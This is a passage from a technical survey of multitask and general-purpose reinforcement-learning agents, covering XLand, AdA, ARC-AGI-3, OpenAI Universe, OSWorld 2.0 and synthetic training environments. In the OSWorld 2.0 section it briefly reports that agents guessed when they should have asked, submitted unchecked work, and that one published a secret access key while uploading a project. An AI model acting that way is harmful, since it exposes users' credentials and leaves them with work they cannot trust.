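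With only two tasks, giving both gradients the same length would also have prevented the harm. With three or more, it may not, since the gradients of two similar tasks can together outweigh that of a third. PCGrad handles this case better, but it needs a separate gradient for every task, which takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of them. And if two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projection reduces both to zero, and neither task improves.

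That can happen when two tasks require different actions on the same screen and nothing in the network's input identifies the task. Adjusting the gradients can't fix this, but adding an instruction to the input can. Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, trained an agent on 200 simulated tasks with and without a written description of each. The descriptions raised its average normalised score from 0.371 to 0.438 and helped most with a robot arm at a desk, where the observations don't show which object it should move.

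### Networks that stop learning

A deployed agent would also have to learn tasks that nobody thought of when its training began. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Another is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time learns new tasks more slowly than a fresh one would. This is a problem even when keeping old skills hardly matters.

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photographs apart. With standard training, the networks did well at first but got worse on later tasks, until the deep networks learned no better than a shallow one. The researchers found similar losses in reinforcement learning. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, kept the networks learning by repeatedly resetting a small share of the least-used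 units to random values.

One cause is that units go dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training pushes the input below zero for every screen the network sees, the unit's gradient is also zero and it cannot recover. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured dormant units while one agent learned several simulated tasks. Many units in the agent's value network went dormant when it learned from rewards alone. Far fewer did in MR.Q, a version also trained to predict what it will observe next, so the network can learn even when no reward arrives.

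The version with many dormant units still matched or beat Hansen and colleagues' agent on all four groups of tasks in that comparison, so dormant units alone don't determine how well an agent performs. All the tasks were present from the start, as they were in DeepMind's Atari and DMLab-30 experiments. Mixing old and new tasks in every batch protects well against forgetting, but these experiments don't show how well such a network would learn a 58th game after finishing the other 57.

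### Gato and learning by imitation

DeepMind's Gato (2022) is probably the best-known example of one network with many skills. With the same weights, it plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind counted 604 tasks in all. Gato learned them by predicting the next action or word in recorded examples, not from reward, though most of the game and simulator recordings came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning. Hansen and colleagues put the number of these recordings at more than 63 million.

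Gato stores hundreds of different policies in one network, so limited capacity probably isn't what held back the Atari network. But Gato learned those policies by imitation, so it isn't evidence that one network can discover them by trial and error. Imitation avoids most of the problems in this section because the correct action is known at every step, the examples don't change as the network learns, and differences in reward size between games don't affect learning. But someone has to produce the examples first, and their quality limits what the network can learn. Gato therefore offers little support for a proposal that relies on sparse rewards because demonstrations are laborious to produce.

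### Larger networks and up to 200 tasks

For years, researchers got little from making reinforcement learning networks bigger. *TD-MPC2* (2023) was an early sign that training on many tasks might change this. It trained world models of five sizes, from 1 million to 317 million parameters, on 80 simulated control tasks. Those models also learned from recordings of specialists. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), Nauman, Cygan and colleagues trained a single value network by trial and error, without recordings, at sizes up to a billion parameters.

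The BRC method combines a large network, whose layers keep their signals at a steady size, with a learned list of numbers that identifies each task. To predict returns, the network divides the range of possible returns into bins and gives each bin a probability, so training becomes a classification problem. The error for each bin then lies between −1 and 1, however large the game's rewards are. Together with rescaling each task's rewards, this serves much the same purpose as PopArt.

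Nauman and colleagues measured interference directly on nine tasks for a simulated humanoid. Gradient conflicts became less frequent as the network grew, and the researchers suggest that methods like PCGrad may be unnecessary beyond a certain size. BRC outperformed PCGrad in their comparisons. When they tested every combination of BRC's three components, the larger network accounted for about 60% of the improvement. Networks trained on one task stopped improving at around 64 million parameters, while the shared network was still improving beyond 250 million.

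On twenty harder humanoid tasks, the gain over specialists was larger than the two points on DMLab-30. The shared network needed half as many steps per task as the best single-task agents and one-fortieth as many weight updates. Each update serves all twenty tasks, which explains a factor of twenty, and the halved number of steps explains the remaining factor of two. However, these tasks all use the same body, so what the network learns about balance in one is useful in nearly all the others.

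Making a network larger isn't enough to reduce interference. With an ordinary architecture, Nauman and colleagues' agents got worse as they grew. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that a larger network brought PPO little or no benefit on two simulated walking tasks, while adding predictions of the next observation helped at every size. A bigger network seems to reduce interference only if the training signal is good enough for it to use the extra capacity, and a sparse reward alone is a poor signal.

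The broadest test so far is the 200-task suite that Hansen and colleagues built, which covers robot arms, walking bodies, simple arcade games and some Atari. Their agent, Newt, learns a world model and plans with it. With 20 million parameters and 100 million steps of practice in total, or half a million per task, it outperformed PPO and two other methods overall. Larger models and batches helped "up to a point". On Atari and two other groups of tasks, Newt often did no better than a network that only imitated demonstrations. The researchers suspect that these tasks have too little in common, which is also the most likely reason for the gap between Atari and DMLab-30 in 2018. MR.Q learned faster than Newt on the full suite, scoring 0.11 against 0.08 after 2 million steps, but the two scored about the same after 10 million.

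By this reasoning, office work should suit a shared network better than Atari does, since expense forms and room bookings use the same browser, mouse and language. Interference still occurs in language models, though, and some developers train specialists separately and combine them afterwards. Newt also relied on specialists, since it started from 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task, which Hansen and colleagues produced by first training 200 separate agents, one per task.

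## XLand and whether skill carries over to tasks never trained on

DeepMind tested Agent57 on the same 57 games it had trained on, as researchers nearly always did with Atari. But an agent copied to thousands of offices will meet forms that its developers have never seen. Researchers can check whether an agent handles unfamiliar tasks by testing it on some that were kept out of training, but a convincing check needs far more tasks than anyone can build by hand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind program that generates tasks, and the agents trained in it from scratch.

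### Goals written as formulas

A task in XLand combines a world, one or two other players, and a goal for each player. To build a world, the program lays floor tiles and ramps on a grid, following rules about which pieces may touch, and then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. The agent sees the world in first person and can pick up objects. The other players include one that stands still, one that moves at random, and the best agents from earlier rounds of training. The same world and goal become harder when a better opponent joins.

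Each goal is a logical formula built from four relations: near, see, on and hold. Applied to the players, objects and coloured floors, these give 212 basic statements. A goal in the test set has up to three options, and each option joins up to three statements or their negations. For example:

(hold(me, purple sphere) AND near(me, yellow cube)) OR on(black cube, blue floor)

Write φ_ij(s) = 1 if statement j of option i is true in situation s, and 0 if it is false. The reward at each step is then

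r(s) = max_i min_j φ_ij(s)

If the agent holds the purple sphere but is far from the yellow cube, the first option gives min(1, 0) = 0. If the black cube is on the blue floor, the second option gives 1, so the reward is max(0, 1) = 1. An episode lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and the agent earns this reward at every step when its goal is true. The agent receives the formula as input but not the reward, so it has to judge from the screen whether it has succeeded.

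The formula is both the instruction and the verifier, so nobody has to write a checker for each new task. Hide and seek needs only see(me, opponent) for one player and not(see(opponent, me)) for the other. But XLand is limited to tasks that these four relations can express, which excludes conditions such as "this receipt belongs to that claim".

Stooke and colleagues calculate that, within that limit, a nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10^16 layouts and the formulas allow more than 10^37 two-player games. Most of them are useless to an agent at the start of training, because the agent would either never earn a reward or earn one without trying.

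### Choosing what to practise

Before the agent trains on a proposed task, it plays ten test episodes, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The system accepts the task if the results meet three conditions:

- The agent seldom earns a high return, so it hasn't already mastered the task.
- The agent usually earns more than the random policy, so its actions make a difference.
- The random policy earns little, so the task requires some skill.

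In the example thresholds given by Stooke and colleagues, a task qualifies for training only if the agent beats the random policy by more than 2 points in all ten episodes and never scores above 450 out of 900. Requiring the agent to beat the random policy deals with the problem of the first reward by postponing hard tasks until practice on easier ones has brought some reward within reach. As the agent improves, easy tasks drop out and harder ones qualify, without a lesson plan like the one Mikolov and colleagues designed for their Learner.

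The thresholds also change during training, through the population-based training that DeepMind had used on DMLab-30. Each agent has its own thresholds, and from time to time a slightly altered copy of a stronger agent replaces a weaker one. To decide which is stronger, the researchers divide each score by the best score known players can get on that game, then compare the agents at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of the results. An agent replaces another only if it does at least as well at all three percentiles and better at one or more. This is stricter than requiring a higher weighted sum J(θ).

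Training ran for five generations. Each generation after the first learned partly by matching the action probabilities of the previous generation's best agent, then continued with reinforcement learning. In the first two generations, the agent earned a reward for making its goal true, then another for making it false again, and so on. This taught it to move things around. An agent with the ordinary reward has reason to leave things alone after a success, since it can't see its reward and might undo the success by accident.

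After two generations, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but its score at the 10th percentile was only 23% of the reference level. Three more generations with the ordinary reward raised these figures to 95% and 82%.

Without the task filter and the alternating reward, early agents learned no meaningful policy. In a later test, removing only the filter cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. The huge supply of training tasks was therefore of little use to the agents without a way to choose among them.

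### Held-out games, and the tasks where the agent scored nothing

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. At the game's normal speed, those steps would take about 845 years.

The researchers set aside a collection of worlds and games for testing. They rejected any training world or game that matched one in the test set, even if the match appeared only after swapping the colours of the objects. They combined 1,678 pairs of held-out worlds and games with seven other players to get 11,746 test tasks. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag.

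The test games are new, but they use the same objects, relations, physics and controls as the training games. Only exact matches are excluded from training, so a training game can differ from a test game by one statement. The result is good evidence that the agent can handle new combinations of familiar elements, but weaker evidence that it can handle new kinds of task.

The agent earned no reward on about 5% of the test tasks. Nearly all of these required it to make the other player hold an object or stand on a certain floor, which Stooke and colleagues consider impossible even for a person. In another, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. The agent earned some reward on every remaining task, though this can mean it met the goal for only one step out of 900.

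Its failures on the handwritten tasks are more informative:

- In one, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm. It fell in and stayed there, because no training world had contained a place without a way out.
- Others required several ramps in a row, and the agent failed at these too.
- In a third kind, the other player followed the agent everywhere, so the agent only had to walk to the right floor. It never discovered this.

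The agent built one ramp. Stuck below a ledge, it threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. DeepMind admits that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it occurs consistently.

The researchers trained the agent a little more, for another 100 million steps on each of a selection of the handwritten tasks. Its average share of the maximum reward rose from 39% to 77%, and it learned to lead its follower to the right floor. A new network trained for the same number of steps reached 9% and earned nothing on most of the tasks. The extra training took half an hour because the simulator is fast, but at normal speed 100 million steps take about five months.

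### AdA and memory across attempts

People usually do better on their second try at a new game, but the XLand agent forgot everything between episodes, so it did not improve unless its weights were updated. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) introduced AdA, an agent without this limitation.

The team first added hidden rules to XLand. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The task may hide which objects react or what they produce, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every attempt, but the agent keeps its memory of what it has seen and done and the rewards it received.

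Suppose one of four pairs of objects produces the object the agent needs, and the right pair varies from task to task. The agent has time to test one pair per attempt. Without memory, it succeeds a quarter of the time, or 1.5 times in six attempts on average. With memory, it can test the pairs in turn and then repeat the one that worked. Its first success is equally likely to come on attempt 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it succeeds 6, 5, 4 or 3 times in total, or 4.5 times on average.

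Reinforcement learning on the total reward from all six attempts therefore favours a policy that tests pairs, remembers which one works and repeats it. Memorising the right pair would not help, because the next task has a different one. After enough tasks, the weights hold a procedure for learning that the agent can apply to a new task without changing the weights. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. It especially suits an agent distributed as a snapshot, since every copy can adapt to its own office without further training.

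AdA's memory uses a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can access earlier moments directly. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed set of numbers, did not adapt in these tasks. As in the original XLand, the team selected tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, and this again worked much better than random selection.

On 1,000 held-out tasks, additional attempts improved AdA's score in more than 80% of cases. The team then compared AdA with people on 30 handwritten tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the human players', especially over the first few attempts. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, such as one that required using one object to move another, which rarely comes up in XLand. AdA solved others that people couldn't, probably because those tasks required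 very precise control. The human players also complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

AdA adapts about as fast as a person, but only in a world like the one it trained in. It took 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play, to learn to adapt.

Its results improved with scale in several ways:

| What the team increased | Range | Effect on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer parameters | 6 million to 265 million | Higher scores, with larger gains when the agent had more attempts |
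| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, again with larger gains over more attempts |
| Available tasks | 200 million to 25 billion | Higher scores, with a larger gain for the larger network |

In the last row, a large network trained on 200 million tasks still seemed to fit them too closely, and it did better when it could draw on 25 billion. Larger networks also helped less when the tasks were too simple. They were not always the best use of computing power, because each step took more computation.

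### Fine-tuning as a simpler alternative

Meta-learning is complicated and may not be necessary. A simpler method is to train one policy on many tasks in the ordinary way, then continue training it on each new task. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, found that this method did at least as well as three meta-learning methods.

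Mandi and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy for meta-learning. Many used variations of a single task, such as the same simulated body running forwards or backwards. They instead used new levels of the platform game CoinRun, new tasks for a simulated robot arm, and new Atari games.

In CoinRun, each agent trained on up to 10,000 levels and was tested on 20 others. Fine-tuned agents learned the new levels fastest and finished with the highest scores. Agents using RL², a method that keeps a memory across attempts as AdA does, did not improve on the new levels at all. With the robot arm, agents trained on ten tasks and were then given an eleventh with sparse reward and no demonstrations. Fine-tuning matched one meta-learning method on that task and clearly beat both another and training from scratch. However, the agents had received five demonstrations for each of the ten training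 tasks, so they did not learn from sparse reward alone.

This result came before AdA and doesn't contradict it. The RL² agent used a recurrent memory, which also failed in the AdA team's own comparison, and it trained for 100 million steps, compared with AdA's 100 billion. The kind of task also matters. Mandi and colleagues suspect that their robot tasks looked so different from one another that the agent could recognise each from a single picture and never learned to use its memory. In AdA's world, two tasks can look the same but follow different hidden rules, so an agent that ignores its memory does badly. Choosing between the two approaches would require comparing AdA with an equally large policy that learns new tasks by fine-tuning, and no experiment here does that.

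For the office agent, the choice affects how long it takes to adapt and how many sets of weights it needs. Fine-tuning in CoinRun took 2 million steps per level, which at two seconds per click would take 46 days on one desktop. AdA's main test allows up to 13 attempts, which take at most 3,900 steps in total, or just over two hours at the same speed. Fine-tuning also produces a new set of weights for each task, unless engineers merge the changes back into one network. AdA needs only one set, but the team clears its memory after each series of attempts, so an office agent that worked this way would have to work out the same form again the next day.

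### A theorem about world models

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices. An agent with only a large collection of habits, and no such model, could not reach that range of goals.

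Let p*(g) be the highest probability with which any policy could reach goal g. The theorem applies to an agent that reaches every goal in the range with probability at least

(1 − δ) p*(g)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far it may fall short of the best policy. The range has to include long and rather odd goals, because the proof uses them to question the agent.

Suppose a "submit" button works 70% of the time and an outsider wants to learn this from the agent. She offers it a choice between two goals. In the first, the button works at most k times in 100 presses, and in the second it works more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. If k is 50, a good agent chooses "more than 50", and if k is 90, it chooses "at most 90". By trying every k, she finds that the agent switches at about 70, so the button must work about 70% of the time, and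 she learns this without pressing it herself. Repeating this for each action and outcome gives her a model of the whole environment. The estimates are more accurate when the agent fails less often and can handle longer goals.

The original proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other, and that its choices are not random. Office work breaks several of these assumptions, since a sent email can't be taken back and a screen shows only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random.

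The theorem doesn't show how an agent acquires its model, whether sparse reward can produce one, or how many episodes that would take. It also covers only new goals in a single environment, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions in one office and fail in another. An agent that is good at a few goals doesn't have to know much. When Stooke and colleagues examined the XLand agent's network, they could tell from it whether the agent's current goal was satisfied, although the agent never saw its reward. They found no trace of the facts that mattered only to the options it wasn't pursuing. As Zhu points out, a policy can capture the parts of the world that affect its decisions without a separate world model.

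### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

XLand's agents receive their goal as a formula, but in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player has to work out the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out goals among the skills the games are meant to test.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) requires each game to be unlike existing video games and the others in the set. A game may rely only on very basic knowledge, and a person should be able to solve it in about 20 minutes. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Each has at least six levels. The first shows the player how the game responds, without written instructions, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new ideas.

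According to *VISTA* (2026), an agent gets full credit for a level if it uses as many actions as people playing for the first time, slightly extra for using fewer, and less for using more. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. An agent that finishes a game by trying everything therefore scores poorly. The score measures learning speed during the test, as the AdA study did, but doesn't account for practice before the test.

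When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation later reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its actions. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies. The 37-point gap shows how much a model's performance on new tasks can depend on the software it runs with.

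A rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence that a trained model can now learn unfamiliar games quickly, but much weaker evidence of what made that possible. The models were first trained on large amounts of human text. OpenAI and Anthropic may then have added practice in generated software environments, or in games like the 25 that ARC Prize has made public. Neither company publishes full details of the training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from sparse rewards.

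## OpenAI Universe and computer-use agents

XLand's billions of tasks all took place in the same toy world. Five years earlier, OpenAI had sought more variety in existing software. In December 2016 it released Universe, a platform that connected learning agents to games, websites and other programs. IT Pro's *OpenAI teaches artificial intelligence with Universe software* quotes OpenAI's goal of "a single AI agent" that could use its experience in Universe to master unfamiliar environments quickly.

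Every program in Universe had the same interface: the agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements, as a person would. XinReality's *OpenAI Universe* explains that each program ran in a container, a sealed package of software that works the same way on any machine. The agent connected to it through ordinary remote-desktop software, so OpenAI didn't need the program's source code. Silicon UK put the number of environments at about a thousand. An agent that had learned to use a menu in one program could, in principle, use one in the next, because its inputs and outputs stayed the same. Jack Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter at the launch that environments and computing power might now matter more than fixed datasets.

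### Scores read off the screen

The shared interface gave the agent observations and actions, but no reward. A web form has no score, and a game usually keeps its score in memory that an outside program can't easily read. For games that displayed their score, OpenAI trained an image-recognition network to read the digits from the screen. For small browser tasks, such as clicking a named button, a script in the web page checked the result. Both methods required separate work for each program, and OpenAI had reward functions for only about 100 of the 1,000 Flash games in the first release.

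Training through remote desktops was also slow. A game emulator can wait while the agent chooses an action and then compute the next frame as fast as the processor allows, but a program behind a remote desktop keeps running at its own speed. IMPALA played 200 million frames of each Atari game, which would take 39 days at 60 frames a second, or 13 minutes at the 250,000 frames a second that its actors reached together. OpenAI could run many desktops side by side, but each needed computing power to draw, compress and send its screen.

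The connection also added a delay. If the picture takes a tenth of a second to arrive and the key press takes another tenth to return, a ball moving at 60 frames per second is 12 frames further along when the agent's action takes effect, so the agent has to learn to aim ahead. If the delay varies, the same action on the same screen can succeed once and fail the next time.

MIT Technology Review reported a different doubt from Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement learning researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University. She was excited by Universe but pointed out that its agents learn by making many errors, which may be unacceptable where they interact with people, as in education or health care.

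OpenAI later abandoned Universe and directed its users to Gym Retro, a library of old console games that run in fast emulators.

### Karpathy's explanation

Andrej Karpathy worked on a Universe agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence and wanted an agent that could do work more like an accountant's. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the project had been "way too early". An agent that presses keys at random finds too few rewards to learn from, however much computing power its developers use. Developers now train computer-use agents on top of large language models, and Karpathy thinks the Universe agent lacked the knowledge these models already have.

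Suppose a form asks the agent to enter the surname Baker. Choosing five letters at random produces the right name about once in 12 million attempts, and the agent still has to find the "submit" button. A pretrained model can read the request and copy the name, so it may earn its first reward within a few attempts.

Patel objected that animals make sense of the world without language, so perhaps a machine could learn from the screen alone. Karpathy replied that a zebra runs within minutes of birth, which means evolution had already supplied most of that ability. He regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. Patel answered that evolution supplies a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy thinks pretraining supplies both, and that the knowledge may even hold agents back when they meet something unlike what is on the internet.

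Universe can't settle this argument because its agents not only lacked pretraining but also practised slowly and had rewards in only a fraction of the programs. By contrast, the Craftax agent that learned from scratch had a simulator fast enough for 20 billion steps.

A more recent experiment keeps much of Universe's design but starts from a pretrained model. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that sees only the Minecraft screen and acts through the game's mouse and keyboard controls. At each step it can specify these inputs directly or give a higher-level command that another program translates into them. It began as Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that understands pictures and text, and learned from recorded play before practising whole episodes. In that last stage the training maximised

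E[r(τ) − λ l(τ)]

where r(τ) is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 otherwise, l(τ) is the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the model writes, and λ sets the penalty for each token. Between two ways of succeeding, the agent therefore learns to prefer the shorter.

After practicing on only 30 tasks, the agent outperformed versions with a single kind of action on a test of more than 800 tasks. Before this practice, however, it had already learned a good deal about Minecraft from the recordings. SEAgent's developers first trained specialists for separate programs, whereas He and colleagues trained one policy throughout.

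### OSWorld 2.0 and the unfinished expense claim

Tests for computer-use agents still rely on screenshots, clicks and typing. The original OSWorld has 369 tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), and Claude Opus 4.8 solves 83.5% of a revised version. But a typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

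One of them is an expense claim, for which the agent has to read the company's guidelines, work out the correct amount from messy receipts, and match the purchases to emails and bank records. The employee's details are only in an old report. A new email may arrive while the agent is working and change what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

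Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark reports two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas:

Partial = (100/N) Σ s_i

Binary = (100/N) Σ 1[s_i = 1]

Here N is the number of tasks, s_i is the score on task i from 0 to 1, and the expression in brackets counts 1 only for a perfect score. If an agent scores 1, 0.9 and 0.5 on three tasks, its partial score is 80% but its binary score is 33%. The best results in June 2026 were far apart on the two measures:

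| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

OpenAI has since reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. That figure includes partial credit, so it should be compared with 54.8%, not 20.6%, and it doesn't show how many tasks Astra finished. Scores can also cover different sets of tasks. *RSIAgent* uses an August release of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that run offline, one of which counts as zero because its setup failed.

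The binary score matters more to someone who wants a claim paid. It falls steeply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take longer than 163 minutes. An agent trained on those longest tasks with a reward of 1 or 0 would get no reward to learn from, like the early agents in Montezuma's Revenge. A reward for each checkpoint would help it start learning, but someone has to write the checkpoints.

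The agents failed by forgetting constraints, missing messages that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked, and submitting work without checking it. They rarely failed because they couldn't click or write code. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. Some also caused harm. For example, one successfully uploaded a project but published a secret access key with it.

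Practice on such a desktop is still slow. The test software waits three seconds after each action. Opus 4.7 uses 318 actions per task when it takes them one at a time, so the waiting adds up to 16 minutes. At $72 per attempt, a hundred thousand attempts by Opus 4.8 would cost about $7 million, although a company that runs its own model would pay less than the public price.

### Building an environment that can return a reward

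OpenAI built Universe from existing programs and looked for rewards in them. Developers of training environments now usually build the program and its verifier together. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes how this works in the original OSWorld. Each task has a written instruction, a saved image of a virtual computer with the right files and windows open, and a script that inspects the computer at the end and returns the reward. Reloading the image resets the computer for the next attempt.

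For an expense portal, the parts could be as follows:

- The starting state is a database with employees, receipts and earlier claims.
- The tools are the actions that the agent can take, such as clicking on the screen or calling functions named "find_receipt" and "submit_claim".
- The task text tells the agent what to do, for example to claim Tuesday's taxi fare.
- The verifier checks that the database holds exactly one new claim and that it is correct.
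- The reset restores the original database, so that an earlier success doesn't leave the claim already filed.

The wording of a task can change its difficulty considerably. In Calendar Gym, an environment built around a calendar service, agents succeeded on about 90% of tasks that gave the calendar's exact identifier, but on only about 40% of tasks that described the calendar in ordinary language. Real users seldom know such identifiers, so an environment that always supplies them leaves out a skill the agent will need.

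OSWorld 2.0 includes copies of 31 web services, such as email and banking, because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and can't return to an earlier state. People wrote most of the tasks. Two other people worked through each task independently, and several AI agents then attempted it to expose loopholes. A language model also generated task proposals, but many had unrealistic files or strung together unrelated steps. This process produced 108 tasks, which is enough for a test but very few for training.

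### EnvScaler and its 191 synthetic environments

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) automated nearly all of this work. In its environments, the agent calls functions in a Python program and reads the text they return, instead of using a screen. This avoids the delays of a remote desktop but gives up Universe's shared interface.

The procedure starts from existing collections of tasks for language models. A task such as cancelling an order implies a shop with customers, orders and rules. A language model describes that shop, and the system removes near-duplicate descriptions. The model then plans what data the shop stores, which rules apply and which tools an agent could use, and writes the code for each tool. The resulting environments have about 19 tools on average.

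Two more language-model agents test the program. One calls the tools without seeing their code and sometimes makes deliberate mistakes, such as trying to delete a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the code and checks whether each result is correct. After 100 rounds, the system keeps the environment only if at least 85% of the results were correct. This left 191 environments.

Next, a model fills each environment with data and writes a task that fits it. Doing this in the opposite order could produce a request to cancel an order that isn't in the database. A model then divides the task into K conditions and writes a function f_k for each, which returns 1 if the final state S meets the condition and 0 otherwise. The reward is

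R = (1/K) Σ f_k(S)

If an order should have status "cancelled", a refund of $40 and no other changes, an agent that gets the status and refund right but also deletes another order earns a reward of 2/3. The reward still comes only at the end of the episode, but a nearly correct attempt earns more than a useless one. Any sequence of actions that leads to the right state earns full reward.

Song and colleagues estimate a cost of about $1 per environment and $0.06 per task. At those prices, the whole set of 191 environments and about 7,000 tasks would cost around $640, before counting any rejected environments. They trained models to imitate a larger model's attempts in 140 environments, and used the other 51 for reinforcement learning. Three tests built by other researchers then measured how well the skills carried over. The scores for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, were:

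| Test | Before training | Imitation | Imitation, then reward | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn | 28.9 | 37.0 | 41.9 | 37.6 |
| Tau-Bench | 38.2 | 41.4 | 44.8 | 42.3 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 60.0 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 63.1 |

(In the paper's results for reward alone, the headings of the last two tests appear to have changed places. The scores before training show which is which.)

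Reward alone did about as well as imitation on two tests, without any examples from the larger model. That is encouraging for the proposal, but the result depended on what the model could already do. Reward alone raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's BFCL score by only 2.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the larger one. Song and colleagues think small models explore too poorly and are hurt more by noisy rewards.

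The synthetic shops are also simpler than real ones. They have no images or network delays, and a language model writes their business rules, which may not match how real companies work. A language model also writes the checks, and a faulty check can reward the wrong result.

### More tasks, environments and harnesses

The public supply of tasks has grown quickly. In July 2026 the company Prime Intellect released 365,000. But the number of tasks is a poor measure of variety. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish new tasks from new environments. Filing another claim in the same expense portal is a new task because the goal or starting state differs, whereas a portal with different buttons, rules or error messages is a new environment. They argue that agents need more environments to cope with unfamiliar software, because more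 tasks mainly teach them to handle rules they already know.

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, with the number of training problems fixed at 20,000. One group of models trained only on writing programs from example inputs and outputs. The other group trained on 5,000 of those problems and 5,000 of each of three other kinds: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail.

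The group trained on the mixed set did better on mathematics, which neither group had practised. It solved slightly fewer held-out programming problems on the first try but more within ten tries. By contrast, raising the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought no proportional gain. The four kinds of problem are still closely related, since each asks for a short answer about code. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, they might be better called four families of tasks than four environments.

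EnvScaler's results suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Scores rose fastest as the number of environments increased from 0 to 20, then more slowly. This experiment used imitation instead of reward. The larger sets of environments also contained more examples, so part of the gain may have come from the additional data.

Developers can also alter existing environments. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) uses a program that examines an agent's attempts for a weakness and changes the environment to target it. For example, if the agent finds a mug too easily, the program hides it in a drawer. The program keeps a change only if new attempts show that the task is useful practice and still solvable. The original verifier remains in place, so developers don't have to trust a newly generated one.

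In reinforcement learning in a simulated household, altering the environments raised success on new examples of familiar task types from 81.4% to 87.9%. It had no measurable benefit on task types absent from training, where success went from 89.6% to 88.8%.

Training can also be varied by changing the harness, which made a 37-point difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training a model with many harnesses makes it less dependent on any one of them.

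The researchers divided a harness into five parts: instructions, tools, observations, memory management and working procedure. Each part has three versions. In one version of the tools, the names are meaningless and some tools are decoys that do nothing. From the 3^5 = 243 possible combinations, the researchers chose 18 in which every pair of versions from two different parts occurs exactly twice. They trained one model with these 18 harnesses and another with a single standard harness, on the same tasks and for the same number of steps.

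| Harness used in the test | Trained with one harness | Trained with 18 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard harness | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| 18 unseen combinations | 48.1 | 58.6 |
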